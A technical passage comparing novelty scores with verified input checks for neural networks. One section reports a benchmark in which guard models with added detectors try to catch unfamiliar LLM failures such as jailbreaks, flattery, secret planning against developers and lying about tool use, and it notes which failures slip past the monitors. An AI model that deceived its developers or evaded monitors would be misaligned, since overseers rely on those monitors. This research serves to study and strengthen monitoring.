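Accurate densities can also reflect details that don't matter. For example, a dataset might be half dogs and half cats, with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, all equally common within their species. A model that captures the frequency of each breed gives a typical dog a hundredth of the density of a typical cat. A detector meant to find other animals would treat ordinary dogs as suspicious.

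Some researchers measure typicality instead, because in high dimensions the point with the highest density can be unlike any real sample. For 3,072 independent, normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$ away from it. A typicality test therefore accepts inputs whose log-density is close to the average for the data. This test rejects the centre, but it still depends on the coordinate system because it uses the density. Li and colleagues add that the choice of what to measure is partly arbitrary. For example, the centre is very unusual when measured by its distance from zero, but typical when measured by the average of its 3,072 values.

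A detector could instead use the ratio

$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x)},$$

which compares how likely the input is under the two sources. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But computing it requires a model of the OOD data, and an engineer who had one would already know what to expect.

### Unusual features and uncertain labels

Most practical scores for images use a classifier's features or logits. Li and colleagues argue that neither kind of score measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature scores measure whether the network's representation of the input is unusual. Logit scores, such as softmax probability and energy, measure whether the network's label prediction is uncertain.

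A classifier only has to learn features that separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Its training did not require it to tell dogs from cats, and their features overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

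Li and colleagues tested how much information a network's features contain for telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They took four networks trained on ImageNet and, for each of three sets of unfamiliar images, trained a linear classifier on features from both the familiar and the unfamiliar images. They called this classifier the oracle because a real detector never has the unfamiliar examples. On new images from the same sources, the oracle still confused some of the harder unfamiliar images with familiar ones. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method. That is slightly too strong, since a curved boundary might separate some features that a linear one can't, but a method that never sees the unfamiliar images is unlikely to find such a boundary.

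A second experiment explains much of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that were most useful for detecting a given OOD dataset, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the useful directions differed between datasets, so an engineer can't choose them without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive. For one network, the 32 directions that helped most with unfamiliar objects worsened detection of textures and of plants and animals.

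Logit scores can make familiar inputs look novel and novel inputs look familiar. Some familiar photographs show several objects, so more than one label is right and the network is rightly uncertain. Li and colleagues tested how well the scores separate such photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of objects outside the network's classes, and found an AUROC of only about 0.6. A small network trained on cars and trucks made the opposite error, classifying many dogs as trucks with the same confidence it had for real trucks.

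Across 14 image networks and three OOD datasets, a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images. The largest network, trained on images from across the internet, did better, accepting 45% to 56% of the unfamiliar objects and 33% to 48% of the textures, depending on the logit score.

For a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, FPR@95 was about 95% on SNLI, a dataset built from image captions. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three answers, so the model may well be right about many of the sentences that the detector failed to reject. A high FPR@95 means that the detector often misses a change in the data's source, which doesn't always matter.

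Li and colleagues also tested several proposed remedies:

- **Ensembles and Bayesian methods** estimate how much the network's answer depends on the limits of its training data. That uncertainty shrinks as the data grow, and in a test with three classes the detector got worse with more familiar data.
- **Outlier exposure** trains the network to be uncertain on a collection of strange images. It improved detection on most datasets of new objects, but cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar objects, which the network should have been able to classify.
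- **An extra "anything else" class** worked for inputs similar to its training examples. With cups and skyscrapers as the examples, the network recognised bottles and cans as outsiders. It failed on hamsters and mice, which resembled porcupines, one of its two familiar classes.

Larger and more accurate networks detect OOD images better, and for weak to middling networks AUROC rises almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy. Several top networks scored well because their training data included ImageNet-21K, the collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images, so those images weren't really new to them.

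### When detection can be learned

The experiments leave open whether a better method could work everywhere, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that none can. They call detection learnable in a range of situations if one algorithm, trained only on familiar data, gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error once it has enough examples. The same number of examples must be enough for every situation in the range.

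Overlap between familiar and OOD inputs is the most basic obstacle. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 2 and OOD inputs over the interval from 1 to 3. Let $\alpha$ be the share of inputs that are OOD. Between 1 and 2, the best rule is to accept when $\alpha$ is below one half and to reject when it is above, which gives a lowest possible error of

$$\tfrac12\min(\alpha,\,1-\alpha).$$

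The training data contain no OOD inputs, so they can't be used to estimate $\alpha$, the proportion of inputs that are OOD. An algorithm that accepts inputs in the overlap has an error of $\alpha/2$. If 80% of inputs are OOD, its error is 0.4, while another rule would have an error of 0.1. Adding more in-distribution training data can't remove this gap.

Detection can be impossible even when familiar and OOD inputs don't overlap. If the training data include speeds of 20 and 20.2 m/s, a speed of 20.1 m/s might be familiar or come from an OOD source that produces only that speed. Fang and colleagues prove that detection isn't learnable over all non-overlapping situations if the available rules have a finite VC dimension (a limit on complexity that is normally enough for ordinary classification to be learnable), some rules accept infinitely many inputs, and at least one rule rejects each input.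 Networks of a fixed size generally meet these conditions when the inputs are continuous.

If the number of possible inputs is finite, however, a large enough network makes detection learnable in the non-overlapping case. Digital images meet this condition, but a small photograph has $256^{3072}\approx10^{7398}$ possible values, so the result offers little practical assurance. Fang and colleagues also study a limited number of familiar distributions, such as a fixed list of datasets. They prove that detection is then learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, a single rule can come close to the lowest error on it and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it.

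The most useful positive result applies when every OOD input is more than a fixed distance from all familiar inputs. If the inputs also lie in a closed and bounded region and the familiar classes are themselves learnable, nearest-neighbour detection approaches the best possible performance as the data grow. Fang and colleagues suggest that this describes tasks such as telling handwritten digits from photographs, where both content and style differ.

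In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove that the absence of overlap isn't enough to make OOD detection learnable, even with no limit on the rules and more data allowed in harder situations. For the cases that are learnable, they give a simple principle, which is to accept an input only if no situation consistent with the training data would make it OOD.

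If the guaranteed gap is larger than $\tau$, this principle accepts exactly the inputs within $\tau$ of a training example, which is the same rule the braking controller's score check uses. If OOD inputs in the braking example were always more than 3 away from familiar ones, none would fall inside the three discs. The discs would still include $(23,17)$, which is close to a familiar input but not covered by a proof.

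When the familiar data fill a convex region, the principle accepts the convex hull of the training examples. Garov and Chaudhuri show that this works if the data have a density, but no single number of examples is enough for every such distribution. Without a density, this approach can fail in two or more dimensions, for example when most of the data lie on the edge of a disc. Detection is also learnable without a gap or a convex region if the density of either the familiar or the OOD data changes smoothly enough, because a smooth density can't be concentrated in the tiny spaces between training examples.

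These theorems are consistent with the good results on many benchmarks. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data may have helpful properties, such as a gap, and that benchmarks aren't worst cases.

### Unfamiliar failures of language models

Novelty scores have recently helped with a task for which nobody has certified regions. Companies often pair a language model with a guard model, a classifier that flags unsafe conversations. Guard models learn from examples of known failures, so they may miss new kinds. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used their benchmark, MOOD, to test whether OOD detectors can catch some of the failures that guard models miss.

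Existing guard models were trained on vast collections of failures, so it is hard to find a new kind to test them on. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and held out seven kinds of failure for testing. These include jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), extreme flattery, secret planning against the developers, lies about the use of software tools, and insecure code.

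They added two detectors to the guard model. One is a Mahalanobis distance on the guard model's internal values at the last token, the final word or word fragment of the conversation. The other is perplexity, a likelihood score from a second language model trained on safe conversations. For a conversation of $N$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_N$, it is

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big).$$

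Text is made of discrete symbols, so each conversation has a probability rather than a density, and relabelling the symbols doesn't change that probability. The problem Le Lan and Dinh describe for continuous coordinates therefore doesn't arise in the same form for text.

The combined score is the guard model's score plus a weight $\lambda$ times the detectors' score. Feng and colleagues chose $\lambda$ and the threshold without using any of the seven new failures. They chose the largest $\lambda$ that didn't reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, and set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of familiar safe ones.

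Their reported averages include the familiar unsafe conversations as an eighth test set, so the table also gives the average over the seven new failures alone, calculated from their results for each set.

| Monitor | Familiar unsafe, caught | Seven new failures, caught | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, guard only | 90.8% | 31.3% | 38.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, with perplexity | 91.1% | 36.3% | 43.1% |
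| Gemma 2 9B, with Mahalanobis | 91.3% | 38.1% | 44.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, with both | 91.1% | 39.2% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, guard only | 83.9% | 21.5% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, with both | 84.2% | 29.9% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, guard only | 88.6% | 28.5% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, with both | 88.8% | 37.0% | 43.5% |

The names give each model's family and its size in billions of parameters. With both detectors, the Qwen guard model with 1.5 billion parameters caught slightly more than a guard model over 20 times its size. Most of its advantage came from secret planning, where it caught 43.3% of cases and the large model caught 24.8%. The large model was still better at catching replies that try to control the user. In the Gemma family, the smallest model with both detectors averaged 34.8%, below the 40.4% average of the largest guard model alone. Adding both detectors raised the average for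 all six models, by 0.4 to 7.5 percentage points.

With both detectors, the Gemma 9B monitor caught 70% of the jailbreaks but only 2.2% of the conversations with hidden tool use and 0.6% of those with insecure code. Perplexity is averaged over the whole conversation, so a few strange words in a long, ordinary exchange barely change it. The Mahalanobis distance alone did somewhat better on these two sets, catching 8.5% and 1.8%.

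The detectors also flagged harmless conversations in an unfamiliar language. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the distance reduced this to 7.6%, and the monitor still caught as many failures as before. A developer who notices such false alarms can therefore correct them with a few added examples, provided that someone first checks that the unfamiliar conversations are safe.

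## What is lost when a score replaces the membership test

The safety argument for the exact test relies on $A\subseteq C\subseteq P$, meaning that every accepted input lies in the certified set and the property holds throughout that set. A score check instead accepts $S_\tau$, the set of all inputs that score at most $\tau$, so the argument needs $S_\tau\subseteq C$, or at least $S_\tau\subseteq P$. Constructing a score guarantees neither inclusion, because an engineer can fit the score and set the threshold without checking whether the network's outputs satisfy the property.

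The data used to fit a score can even include known failures. One network that Guérin and colleagues used misclassifies 127 of its own 50,000 training photographs, and a nearest-neighbour score fitted to all 50,000 accepts those 127 at any usable threshold. They recommend leaving such examples out. For a check that draws boxes around a network's features, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in false alarms. Leaving out known failures doesn't remove undiscovered ones that lie between the examples.

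The argument breaks down even if the network never fails. Suppose the braking controller brakes everywhere in the disc around $(22,18)$, but nobody has proved it. Then $S_3\subseteq P$ is true, and the score check never causes a false acceptance. But the engineer doesn't know that $S_3\subseteq P$, so can't use it as a premise. If a regulator asks why the vehicle may act on the network's command at $(23,17)$, the engineer can answer only that a training point lies 1.41 away.

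### A bound on false acceptances

Let $X$ be an input the system meets in operation. If the proofs are valid, the property holds everywhere in $C$, so an input on which it fails must lie outside $C$. Every false acceptance is therefore an accepted input outside $C$, which gives

$$\Pr\big(X\in A\text{ and }\psi(f(X))\text{ fails}\big)\ \le\ \Pr(X\in A\setminus C).$$

For a sound exact test, $A\setminus C$ is empty, so the right-hand side is zero whatever inputs the system meets. For a score, an engineer has to estimate the right-hand side, for example by running both checks on recorded inputs and counting those that only the score check accepts. This requires no labels. If inputs were spread evenly over the braking controller's three discs, the estimate would be about $22/85\approx26\%$. For images, $C$ contains almost no new inputs, so the bound is close to the share of all inputs that the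 score check accepts. That share is often around 95%, which makes the bound useless.

The bound is pessimistic because it treats every unproved input as a failure. A direct test usually gives a much lower figure, but someone has to know the right output for each test input. If the network fails on a share $q$ of accepted inputs, then $n$ independent accepted inputs all pass with probability $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

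$$q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n,$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. If 3,000 accepted test inputs produce no failures, $q$ is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. A single failure among them would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

This result applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, which must be independent. At 50 inputs a second, 3,000 consecutive inputs cover one minute of driving, and most are nearly identical to the one before. The engineer must also fix the threshold $\tau$ before testing. If the engineer lowers $\tau$ until the failures disappear, the bound must be computed again on new inputs.

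### A known false-alarm rate is a different guarantee

Engineers usually set $\tau$ on held-out data to limit false alarms, and conformal methods guarantee that limit. If a new input comes from the same source as 999 held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so a check that rejects the 50 highest ranks rejects it with probability at most 5%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives this guarantee for any score, but notes that catching outliers depends on choosing a score suited to the expected outliers.

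The basic guarantee holds only on average over possible sets of familiar inputs, so an unlucky set could make the check reject too often for as long as the engineer uses that set. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives a stronger guarantee that holds for the particular set the engineer has, and it also bounds the false-alarm rate at every threshold at once. Both results limit how often the check rejects familiar inputs, but not how often the network fails on the inputs that the check accepts.

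A detector that rejects few familiar images can still accept most out-of-distribution ones. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors on 17 image datasets, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. Every detector accepted at least 89% of the out-of-distribution images on its worst dataset.

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a detector that collects clear outliers while it runs and uses them to recognise later ones. In a stress test, an attacker made the outliers slightly more like unusual examples of familiar inputs. The average false-alarm rate stayed near the promised 5%, but the share of outliers caught fell from 61.5% to 21.6%.

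### Novel inputs and wrong outputs

Even a perfect detector of novel inputs accepts familiar ones that the network gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues measured the effect by using the known source of each image to simulate such a detector, in 54 combinations of network and unfamiliar data. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the network was always wrong about them, and the detector caught all these errors. But in more than half of these tests, it missed over 7% of the network's total errors, all on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or deliberately altered, and it also rejected many of these images that the network had classified correctly.

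These results depend heavily on how common novel inputs are. For example, a network might be 93% accurate on familiar images and wrong on all novel ones. In a test with 10,000 images of each kind, a perfect novelty detector catches 10,000 of the network's 10,700 errors, or 93%. In a test with 10,000 images in total, of which 1% are novel, the network makes 100 errors on novel images and 693 on familiar ones, so the detector catches 100 of 793 errors, or 13%.

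Dario and colleagues tested an input check for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The check measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges, and entropy (how varied the pixel values are). It rejects an image if any of these is outside the range learned from the training images. They ran it on 2,212 synthetic images and on altered copies. The shares below follow from their results.

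| Images | Network wrong | Wrong results rejected | Right results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Slightly out of focus | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| Moderate frosted-glass blur | 39% | 16% | 22% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% |
| Light random noise | 32% | 100% | 99.7% |

In every row, the check rejects right and wrong results at similar rates. On the unaltered images, rejecting 19% at random would have removed nearly as many errors. The check responds to how unusual an image looks, which is a poor indicator of whether the network has found the runway.

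A check that uses the network's internal values did better on the unaltered images, rejecting 20% of the wrong results and 8% of the right ones. Dario and colleagues also combined both checks with a third that tests whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within set limits. Together, the three rejected 48% of the wrong results and 39% of the right ones. The researchers conclude that the systems would not be available often enough for safety-critical use.

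Errors can also occur without any visible sign of novelty. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) points out that an image can look valid and produce a confident output even though the network's internal values lack the features its final layers rely on. It proposes checking for those features directly, which would complement checks on the input and the output. Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, lists all three as targets in its guidance on runtime monitoring.

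### When conditions change

If a vehicle moves from a test track to a city, the exact test may return yes less often, but a proof still backs each yes. If a novelty score replaces the test, its error rate measured on the track is not guaranteed to hold in the city.

Suppose that, on the test track, 0.1% of the inputs accepted by the braking controller's score check lie outside $C$, and that the network fails on half of these. The error rate among accepted inputs is then 0.05%, and a test of 3,000 of them has a 22% chance of finding no failures. Suppose the same network, score and threshold are then used in the city, where vehicles more often approach obstacles at about 22 metres and 17 m/s, and a third of the accepted inputs lie outside $C$. If the network still fails on half of those, the error rate is 17%.

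Choosing a threshold for conditions that nobody has seen is also hard. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of tuning thresholds across 216 combinations of image classifier, check and threat. The threats included new objects, blurred images and deliberate alterations. Tuning worked best when the data included the threat the check would later face, but an engineer who has such data would normally use it to train the network.

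Adding examples of the eight other threats to the tuning data didn't make up for the missing one, and tuning on familiar data alone worked at least as well. Setting the threshold to accept 95% of correct results, a common practice, did worse than tuning it on both measures that balance missed errors against false alarms.

### When someone searches for failures

An adversary doesn't have to draw inputs from any distribution and needs only one accepted input that violates the property, even if that input would never appear in a million ordinary tests. With a sound exact test, the property holds for any input in $C$ the adversary chooses. Inputs outside $C$ only trigger the fallback, which can make the system less useful but can't cause a false acceptance.

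Novelty scores do badly against an adversary who alters unfamiliar inputs to look familiar. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, tested several scores on photographs altered in this way. With changes of at most 8/255 per pixel, the AUROC of the softmax score fell to 0.04, which means it nearly always rated the altered photographs as more familiar than the genuinely familiar ones. The best version of their own defence, which also measures how much a score varies when random noise is added to the image, reached an AUROC of 0.59. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar photographs, it accepted 82% of the altered ones.

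In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) found no earlier detector that did better than guessing against changes of this size. They trained a detector whose internal values tend to return to a stable state after a small disturbance. It scored 0.80 on one pair of datasets and 0.67 with the datasets swapped, though a better attack than those they tried could lower these scores. They also found that existing detectors are vulnerable to changes that aren't deliberate, a concern for systems exposed to sensor noise or different lighting.

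Testing a detector against an attacker who ignores it can be misleading. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) studies a score based on whether the network's answer stays the same under small changes to the image. The score's AUROC for distinguishing attacked images from clean ones was 0.80 when the attacker ignored the score and 0.09 when the attacker took it into account.

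Some results from the same experiment favor scores. As the attacker put more effort into evading detection, the attack fooled the network less often, and the score still ranked wrong answers above right ones fairly well (0.79 to 0.87). An altered image that passes the check does no harm if the network still classifies it correctly. But this evidence covers one kind of attack and doesn't rule out an image that both passes the check and fools the network.

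### Reasons for a rejection

When the exact test rejects $(23,17)$, it can return the reasons: the distance is 3 metres too large for $R_1$, and the speed is 3 m/s too low for $R_2$. Anyone can check this, and an engineer can see which region to try to prove next. When the test accepts an input, it can return the region that contains the input, and an auditor can rerun the verifier on that region.

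The score check rejects $(55,28)$ because $25.18>3$, which shows only that the input is far from the data. With images, the score may not distinguish a dirty lens from an unfamiliar object, although the first requires cleaning and the second more training data. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares the scores of several kinds of unusual image. The detectors separated all of them well from familiar photographs, but the scores for the different kinds overlapped heavily. Even a classifier trained to identify the kind from the score was much less accurate than the detectors were at separating unusual images from familiar ones.

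The loss varies between designs. The runway check can report that an image is too bright, which is a better explanation than a list of violated inequalities in 66 dimensions would be.

### Proofs about the whole system

A proof about a network is often one step in a larger proof about a vehicle. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, use a standard rule for combining such steps:

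$$\frac{\langle E,M_1,G\rangle\qquad\langle\text{true},M_2,E\rangle}{\langle\text{true},M_1\parallel M_2,G\rangle}$$

Here $M_1$ stands for the conventional parts of a system, $M_2$ for the part with the network, and $M_1\parallel M_2$ for the two working together. If $M_1$ achieves the goal $G$ whenever the assumption $E$ holds, and $M_2$ always satisfies $E$, then the whole system achieves $G$.

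For the braking vehicle, $E$ could be "whenever the check returns yes, the command is to brake". The exact test and its proofs establish this for every input. An engineer can then prove that the vehicle stops in time without examining the network again, and can reuse that proof if a new network and its certified regions satisfy the same $E$.

A score check with a measured error rate doesn't establish $E$, because $E$ allows no exceptions. The engineer could try a probabilistic version of $E$. If each command is wrong with probability at most 0.1%, the probability of at least one wrong command in $N$ steps is at most $0.001N$. This bound reaches 1 after 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds at 50 steps a second. The 0.1% rate may also not hold over a longer run, because the network's commands affect which inputs it receives next.

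Păsăreanu and colleagues face this difficulty with an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. They consider it infeasible to prove that the perception network satisfies $E$. They compute the least restrictive $E$ that keeps the aircraft on the taxiway and, rather than a novelty score, use a runtime monitor that checks whether the network's outputs satisfy it. The aircraft may have no independent measurement of its true position, so the monitor can rely on the network's estimates alone, but it must then be stricter and may reject some safe sequences of estimates.

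### What a score adds

The largest gain from using a score is coverage. A score check can be designed to accept 95% of familiar images or sentences, and it works with networks far too large for any verifier.

A score can also flag faults that the written property omits. Suppose the braking controller's distance sensor sticks at 12 metres while the vehicle travels at 21 m/s on an empty road. The input $(12,21)$ lies in $R_1$, so the exact test returns yes and the network brakes, as proved. The vehicle slows sharply for no reason, perhaps with a lorry behind it. The property requires braking for certain inputs but does not cover whether the sensor readings are correct.

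The simple score accepts $(12,21)$ too. A score for the last ten distance readings could notice the fault. If all the recorded sequences come from approaches at about 20 m/s, the distance falls by 0.4 metres per step. Ten identical readings then differ from every recorded sequence by at least

$$0.4\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i=0}^{9}(i-4.5)^2}\approx3.6,$$

so a threshold of 3 would reject them. A rule against ten identical readings would do the same, but somebody has to think of it first. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan observe that written specifications are usually incomplete, and that for complex systems the intended operating conditions are often defined only implicitly, by the data collected. A score based on that data can react to a fault that nobody listed.

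The runway experiment provides some evidence of this. A check on the aircraft's position and attitude has simple rules that are easier to verify, but it can't detect fog or noise, which don't change those values. The image check rejected nearly every image with heavy fog or even light noise. The jump from 19% of images rejected to almost all of them is a clear sign that the camera or the weather has changed, though the rejections don't identify which results are wrong.

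### When a measured error rate is good enough

The exact test has no false acceptances if its premises hold, but the whole system can still fail when the fallback does. Let $\kappa$ be the coverage, $a$ the share of inputs that the score check accepts, $q$ the network's failure rate on those inputs, and $r$ the failure rate of the fallback, assumed to be the same for all inputs. The system's overall failure rate is then

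$$(1-\kappa)\,r\ \text{ with the exact test,}\qquad aq+(1-a)\,r\ \text{ with the score.}$$

In one example, the score accepts $a=95\%$ of inputs, the network fails on $q=0.1\%$ of those, and the fallback fails on 0.5% of inputs. At 1% coverage, the system fails on 0.495% of inputs with the exact test and 0.12% with the score, so the score is safer. At 90% coverage, the exact test lowers the failure rate to 0.05% and is safer than the score. When coverage is close to zero, the score is safer whenever the fallback fails more often than the network does on the inputs the score accepts.

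This comparison is only as accurate as the estimate of $q$. An office that sorts letters by handwritten postcode could rely on such an estimate because the test letters can come from the same stream as future ones, few people would gain from forging a digit, and a mistake delays one letter. A clerk reads the rejected envelopes and can also check a random sample of the accepted ones each day, so the office would notice if the error rate rose. De la Jara and colleagues likewise advise retesting a detector whenever the data or the model changes.

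The case for a score is much weaker for a controller that acts 50 times a second. An error rate of 0.1% would mean a wrong command every 20 seconds on average. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, an engineer would need to test 3 million independent accepted inputs with known correct outputs and find no failures. Any change to the network would require a new test, just as it would require new proofs.

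Supporters of measured rates can fairly reply that a proof carries risk too, since the verifier may have a bug or the program may run the wrong version of the network. Testing the accepted inputs can reveal such mistakes, so it is worth doing even when the system uses an exact test. However, testing 3,000 inputs without finding an error could still miss a bug that affects only a few regions.

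## Learned checks whose accepted inputs are verified

Sometimes an engineer can prove the property for every input that a learned check accepts. The engineer fits a simple shape, such as a box, to the training data, verifies the network on every point in the shape, and tests at runtime whether the current input falls inside. For images, the shape has to lie in one of the network's late layers, which represent the image with far fewer numbers than its thousands or millions of pixels.

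### A polytope around the network's internal values

Cheng and colleagues used this method on the Audi network, which suggests a route from camera images. Let $e$ stand for the network's earlier layers and $g$ for the later ones, so that $f(x)=g(e(x))$. Starting the proof from all possible images doesn't work. The verifier then always finds counterexamples, such as pictures without any texture, which experts dismiss because no car would meet them. Cheng and colleagues therefore started from the values that real images produce:

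1. Run the network on the training images and record the smallest and largest value of each neuron in a late layer, for example $-0.1$ and $0.6$.
2. Record the smallest and largest difference between each pair of adjacent neurons.
3. Take the polytope $S$ that these limits define, and prove that the later layers $g$ satisfy the property at every point in it.
4. At runtime, check whether $e(x)$ lies in $S$, and raise a warning if it doesn't.

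Limiting the differences between neurons helps when the neurons rise and fall together. Suppose two neurons both range from 0 to 1 in the training data but never differ by more than 0.2, and the later layers compute a steering angle of $3(n_1-n_2)$ that must stay below 1. The ranges alone can't prove this, because they allow the point $(1,0)$, where the angle is 3, even though no training image came near it. Adding the limit on the difference proves that the angle is at most 0.6. For $d$ neurons, the runtime test takes $2d$ comparisons for the ranges and $2(d-1)$ for the differences.

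The earlier layers can be any size, since the verifier never analyses them. Rounding errors in $g$ can invalidate the proof, but those in the earlier layers can't, because the test examines the values that the deployed program actually computed.

### What the proof for the Audi network covers

No formula over pixels picks out images of right-hand bends, so a second trained network, $h$, recognises them from the same late-layer values. What Cheng and colleagues proved is

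$$\forall v\in S:\ h(v)=1\ \Rightarrow\ g(v)\text{ is not far left.}$$

The training images came from one segment of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and from different lanes. Cheng and colleagues could not prove the stronger property that the network's suggested direction is never straight ahead in a right-hand bend. They suspect the network itself is the cause.

They couldn't even state some other properties. A classifier they trained to detect vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. Their explanation is that a network trained to suggest a route discards unrelated information before its last layers.

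The proof assumes that $h$ never misses a bend. Cheng and colleagues define $\gamma$ as the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend that $h$ misses, and state that the guarantee holds with probability $1-\gamma$. The guarantee can sound stronger than it is, because $\gamma$ is a share of all images. If 5% of images show such a bend and $h$ misses 20% of those, the guarantee holds with probability 99%, but the proof doesn't cover 20% of the bends.

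A program could also run $h$ on each image and reject any suggestion to steer far left in a bend. This check needs no proof but depends just as heavily on $h$. As with other output checks, the advantage of having a proof is knowing in advance that a fallback may be needed only for images whose values fall outside $S$.

### Why most familiar images fall inside

Certified cubes around sentences and convex hulls around images miss most new inputs, but a box around late-layer values doesn't have this problem. Take one neuron, $N$ training images and one new image, all drawn independently from the same source. Each of the $N+1$ values is equally likely to be the largest or the smallest, so the new one falls outside the recorded range with a probability of at most $2/(N+1)$. Adding up the $d$ ranges and $d-1$ differences gives

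$$\Pr(e(X)\notin S)\le\frac{2(2d-1)}{N+1}.$$

With 40 neurons and 50,000 training images, this is about 0.3%, so coverage is at least 99.7% if the proof succeeds. The proof is harder, though, because the polytope contains many combinations of values that no image has produced. The bound doesn't hold for consecutive video frames, which aren't independent, or for a road unlike the one in the training data.

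Dividing the data into small clusters, each with its own box, makes the proof easier but weakens the bound. For a new image that belongs to a cluster of 100, the bound on the probability of falling outside a 40-neuron box is $80/101$, or 79%, even without the differences.

### Similar monitors without a proof

Several monitors use learned sets of this kind without verifying any property on them. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record only whether each neuron in a late layer is on or off. For each label, their monitor stores the patterns of correctly classified training images. It flags a new image if its pattern differs from every stored pattern for the predicted label in more than a chosen number of neurons.

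| Images | Differences allowed | Flagged | Flagged images that the network got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Handwritten digits | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |
| Traffic signs, monitor for stop signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Traffic signs, monitor for stop signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

When a monitor allows more differences, each warning is more likely to indicate an error, but the monitor misses more errors. Given the digit network's error rate of 1.19%, the strict monitor flagged about 69% of its errors and the looser one about 16%. The traffic-sign percentages are consistent with a sample of only 240 images, of which the loosest monitor flagged 11, including six that the network had misclassified.

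Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka argue that such a monitor is easier to certify than a statistical one, because any pattern it reports as unseen really is unseen. But a safety argument needs a guarantee about the inputs the monitor accepts, and this one covers only those it rejects. An on-off pattern would also be hard to use as the starting point for a proof, since it limits only the signs of the values, which can be arbitrarily large.

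In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) grouped the training images of each class into clusters and drew a box around the late-layer values of each cluster. They trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and used the remaining classes as novel inputs. They also tested "octagons", which are boxes that also limit how pairs of neurons vary together. On handwritten digits, boxes in four layers caught more novel images and gave fewer false warnings than octagons in a single layer, and took 2 seconds instead of 121.

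In a test with five known digits, enlarging every box by 9% removed all the false warnings. In a verified version, the engineer would have to choose this margin first and then prove the property on the enlarged box. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan add a small margin $\delta$ to both ends of every range before the proof.

*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) adds a second set of boxes around misclassified training images. If a new image falls in both kinds of box, the monitor returns "uncertain". They tested it on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. It rejected very few of the digits, consistent with the bound above, but missed much of the clothing unless the clusters were small.

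Verifying the boxes would not make the monitor better at detecting clothing. If the network were verified to answer 3 for every point in a box, it would also answer 3 for a shirt whose internal values fell in that box. It makes more sense to verify a property such as a limit on the steering angle, which can be worth enforcing whatever the image shows.

### Learned rules and graded boxes

More recent work adds proofs to learned rules and scores to learned boxes. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that starts from the property, runs the network on training data, records where the property holds, and fits a decision tree to the values in a late layer. A path through the tree becomes a rule if every training input that follows it has the same result. One rule for the digit 5 consists of 12 limits on the neurons of a ten-neuron layer. On new images, it matched 78%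 of the correctly classified fives and no other images.

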